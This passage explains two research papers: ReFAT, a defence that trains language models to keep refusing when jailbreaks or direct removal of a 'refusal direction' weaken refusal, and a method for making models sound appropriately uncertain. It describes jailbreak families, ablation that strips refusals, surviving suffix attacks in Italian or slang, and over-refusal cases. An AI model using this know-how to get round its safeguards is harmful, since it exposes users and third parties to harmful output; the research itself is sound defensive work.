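Two papers came out of Yu's internship at FAIR. The first is on refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), a method for keeping a model's refusals intact under attack. Yu wrote it with Virginie Do, Karen Hambardzumyan and Nicola Cancedda, and it appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The second is about models that sound certain when they are wrong.

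### The refusal feature

ReFAT builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the team computed the difference between the mean hidden states for harmful and harmless requests. When they erased this direction from the hidden states, the model largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

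Yu and colleagues call this direction the **refusal feature**. They asked whether ordinary jailbreaks, which change only the text of a request, act on it too. They applied four kinds of attack to 400 harmful requests:

- **Automated suffix:** a program searches for a string that makes the model comply when added to the request.
- **Rewriting:** another language model rewords the request again and again until it works.
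- **Genetic algorithm:** a program produces many variants and keeps developing the most successful ones.
- **Human templates:** people write a framing that works for many requests.

For the attacks that succeeded, the team measured how far and in which direction the altered text had moved the average hidden state. All four kinds of attack moved it against the refusal feature, towards the harmless requests, much more than chance would explain. The match was only partial. In Llama and Mistral, the cosine between the shift and the reversed refusal feature stayed below about 0.6, so most of each attack's effect on the hidden state was in other directions.

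To test whether the shift mattered, the team reran the successful attacks while holding the refusal feature at its average level for unaltered harmful requests. Most of the attacks then failed. Adding the refusal feature can make a model refuse almost anything, but when the team also held it in place during general tests, Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, only fell from 65.9 to 65.5.

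### How ReFAT trains a model

**Adversarial training** teaches a model to behave well while someone disturbs its inputs or hidden states in the most damaging way they can find. Let $z$ measure how strongly a model prefers refusing a harmful request $x$ to answering it, and let $\delta$ be a disturbance of limited size added to the hidden states $h(x)$. The aim is to choose the model's weights $\theta$ so as to achieve

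$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_\delta \; z_\theta\big(h(x)+\delta\big)\Big]$$

The inner part takes a lot of computation because a program has to search for the worst $\delta$ repeatedly as the model changes. ReFAT skips the search and removes the refusal feature instead.

Take the two-number example from earlier, where harmful requests average (5, 2) and harmless ones (1, 2), so that the refusal feature lies along the first number. Suppose a harmful request has the hidden state (6, 3). Removing the feature means replacing the 6 with the harmless average, which gives (1, 3). The request now looks harmless along this direction, but the second number still carries whatever else the model represents about it. In general, with $\hat r$ as the refusal feature scaled to length 1 and $\bar r$ as the harmless average along it,

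$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h) + \bar r$$

During training, the team left out $\bar r$ to save time. The procedure is:

1. **Find the feature.** Every four training steps, run 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests through the model and compute the refusal feature again. The old one goes out of date because training changes the hidden states.
2. **Remove it.** For harmful requests, remove the feature with a probability of 0.5. The team did this in roughly the last three quarters of the layers.
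3. **Train the model to refuse anyway.** The target answer is a refusal whether or not the feature is there, so the model has to learn other signs that a request is harmful.
4. **Leave harmless requests alone.** The model trains on helpful answers to these with its hidden states undisturbed.

The training data had 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 that only look dangerous. Those 150 discourage the model from refusing too often. After training, the model runs normally, with nothing removed.

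### Results in 2024

The table shows the attack success rate, the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, before and after ReFAT. Each figure averages the verdicts of three automated judges.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 → 7.6 | 41.1 → 5.8 | 28.7 → 5.2 |
| Automated suffix | 27.1 → 13.3 | 63.5 → 16.6 | 61.4 → 11.6 |
| Rewriting | 29.9 → 11.5 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 38.4 → 8.8 |
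| Genetic algorithm | 2.1 → 0.9 | 77.4 → 28.5 | 13.0 → 6.5 |
| Human templates | 7.1 → 5.5 | 72.9 → 6.5 | 26.2 → 9.9 |
| Direct removal of the feature | 53.3 → 10.4 | 85.6 → 21.1 | 92.8 → 18.8 |

General ability barely changed. Llama's MMLU score went from 65.9 to 65.2, and it answered about as many harmless but dangerous-looking requests as before. Mistral's rate of answering those requests fell from 92.4% to 88.4%. Ordinary refusal training, which used the same refusal data without removing the feature, had the same effect on Mistral but left Llama's suffix figure at 28.3%. The improvement therefore came from removing the feature rather than from the extra examples of refusals.

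The fall in the last row is the largest for Llama and Gemma, but also the least surprising, since ReFAT trains against direct removal. The rewriting attack is a better test. ReFAT beat every other method on it in all three models, and on Mistral the next best method still let through 39.5%.

Two other methods did better than ReFAT against the suffix attack on Llama. Continuous adversarial training (CAT), which disturbs the numbers that encode the input text, lowered the rate to 11.8%, and latent adversarial training (LAT), which disturbs hidden states, lowered it to 9.1%. ReFAT did better than CAT against this attack on Mistral and Gemma, for which the team did not test LAT. With no attack, ReFAT's rate for Llama was 7.6%, the highest of the five trained versions.

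The paper also describes removing the refusal feature as close to the worst possible disturbance. The evidence is that removing it was worse than each of 99 random disturbances when the feature came from the last few layers. This is an easy test, because a random direction among thousands of dimensions will rarely line up with anything that affects refusal. A comparison with a disturbance found by a proper search would have been a much harder test.

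It is easier to confirm that ReFAT needs little computation, although the 1,700-fold reduction that Yu and colleagues report is too high. A forward pass runs the model, and a backward pass calculates how to change its weights. Each ReFAT training step needs 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass. R2D2, which runs the suffix attack during training, needs 2,566 forward passes and six backward passes. The reported figure is meant to cover all passes, but it matches the forward passes alone (2,566 / 1.5). Counting both kinds gives a reduction of about 1,030-fold (2,572 / 2.5). Compared with CAT and LAT, the reduction is about ninefold.

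Some suffix attacks still succeeded, often by getting the model to answer in Italian or very colloquial English. The team had computed the refusal feature from ordinary English instructions, and suggested using more varied ones in future.

The paper's ethics statement mentions this weakness and warns that better defences could make people overconfident about a model's safety, so testing by attack should continue. It also points out that an operator could use the same training to suppress even harmless content it dislikes. Nothing in the method prevents this, because the developer chooses which requests go in the "harmful" set.

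### Later tests of ReFAT

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left ReFAT out of their comparison because it had no official code and they could not reliably reproduce the reported figures. They did confirm the observation behind ReFAT, finding that six kinds of jailbreak weakened the refusal feature by as much as 83%.

Part of the difficulty is that the paper's text and pseudocode differ, so anyone rebuilding the method has to choose between them. In the text, training erases everything along the refusal feature, which would turn (6, 3) into (0, 3). The pseudocode instead subtracts the whole difference in means, (4, 0), which gives (2, 3).

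In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase (2026) tested their own version of ReFAT on eight models. Four of their five attacks edit a model's weights to remove refusal, and the fifth starts the model's answer with an agreeable opening. They gave each defence a score from 0 to 1 that combines resistance to attack, quality of answers and retained knowledge. ReFAT averaged 0.391, compared with 0.469 for models with no defence. It scored lower than no defence on five models and higher on three, including Mistral-7B. When only the strongest attack on each model counts, however, ReFAT scores 0.230 against 0.170 for no defence, and does better on seven of the eight models.

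This was not a close replication, because the team used different training data and mostly different models. It was also presenting a rival defence, which ranked first. Oddly, when an attacker supplied the opening of the answer, ReFAT raised Qwen2.5-7B's harm score from 0.101 to 0.528. Training a model to refuse shouldn't normally do that, so the data or the rebuilt code may be at fault. But the team also searched over 100 settings for ReFAT on this model, and even the best did worse than no defence. The two studies don't refute the 2024 figures, but they are a good reason not to assume that the method works on other models without careful adjustment.

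### Is refusal a single direction?

ReFAT removes one direction per layer, but later research suggests that refusal involves more than that. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and a model could still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak had suppressed the refusal. The ReFAT paper explains attacks as making harmful requests look safe to the model, but Zhao's result suggests that this explanation is too simple for at least some attacks.

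*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports different directions inside the model for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of requests that are too vague. But steering a model along any of these directions led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

Coalson and Hong found that removing one direction was enough to break refusal in all four models they checked. Their remedy extends ReFAT's idea. They find a refusal direction, train the model to refuse without it, then find the next direction and train the model with both removed, continuing for ten rounds. In the resulting version of Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison version, each round of training removed only the newest direction, and removing all ten afterwards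 raised the rate to 97%.

Across five models and six jailbreaks, the ten-round method let through 1.6% of attacks. DeepRefusal, a 2025 method that resembles ReFAT but removes the refusal direction at random layers and positions, let through 3.3%. LAT, which does not assume any refusal direction, let through 2.1%, but the difference between it and the ten-round method could be due to chance. The ten-round method had a clearer advantage over LAT on harmless requests, where its models answered 88.5% compared with 77.6%.

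### Sounding more certain than the evidence allows

The internship's other paper, *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, is about the gap between how unsure a model is and how unsure it sounds.

To measure how unsure a model is, the team asked it the same question several times with some randomness, grouped the answers by meaning, and computed

$$-\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

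where $p(c)$ is the probability of meaning $c$. If every answer names the same town, the result is 0. If the answers are evenly split among five towns, it is about 1.6. To measure how unsure the model *sounds*, they had another language model rate the wording. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" rates higher than "Bournemouth".

The two measures often didn't match. Many of Llama 3.1's false answers changed from one attempt to the next, yet each sounded certain. The team also found a direction for the wording alone by comparing the questions a model answered most and least hesitantly. Adding this direction to the hidden states made answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound more assertive. A direction computed from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

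The team then used this direction to correct overconfident answers. A detector first flags questions that are likely to produce a hallucination. For those, the method adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the direction to the hidden states, as in the study of reasoning and recall. Here $\alpha$ is the gap between how unsure the model is and how unsure it sounds, up to a fixed maximum. If the wording is already doubtful enough, $\alpha$ is zero. For the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the averages over the three question sets were:

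| Answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False and confident | 32.4% | 22.3% |
| False, confident or not | 32.4% | 25.7% |
| Correct | 48.5% | 46.4% |
| Refused | 19.1% | 27.9% |

Most of the improvement came from answering less often. False answers fell by 6.7 percentage points and correct ones by 2.1, which accounts for the whole 8.8-point rise in refusals. Only 3.4% of all answers ended up false but suitably hedged, although the paper's stated aim was nuanced wording. On PopQA, the question set with the most refusals, Llama declined 55.8% of questions, up from 42.8%. Whether the extra refusals are worth the lost correct answers depends on the use, since a person checking a drug dose would probably prefer a refusal to a confident error, but someone playing a quiz might not.

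Some of the effect also did not depend on the direction. When the team pushed the hidden states of flagged questions in a random direction, confident false answers fell to an average of 28.0%, a drop more than two fifths as large as the full improvement. On TriviaQA, the easiest set, a random push lowered the rate to 20.1%, almost as low as the 19.0% from the real one.

Asking every question several times is slow, so the team also trained simple predictors to estimate both kinds of uncertainty from the question's hidden states. With these predictors, confident false answers averaged 26.8% instead of 22.3%. The method can't supply the right answer, and it will tend to miss a false answer that the model repeats consistently, because the consistency looks like certainty.

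### The method the two papers share

Both papers use the difference in means to find a direction, then test that direction by moving hidden states along it. The uncertainty paper cites the earlier work on refusal as a precedent for this method.

ReFAT needs its direction only during training, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than before, while the uncertainty method has to adjust the hidden states whenever the detector flags a question. Both directions depend on the prompts used to find them. The refusal feature came from ordinary English instructions, and ReFAT's defence was weaker in Italian and slang. The uncertainty direction came from trivia questions with short answers, and the team did not test it on longer answers, which can mix correct facts with made-up ones.
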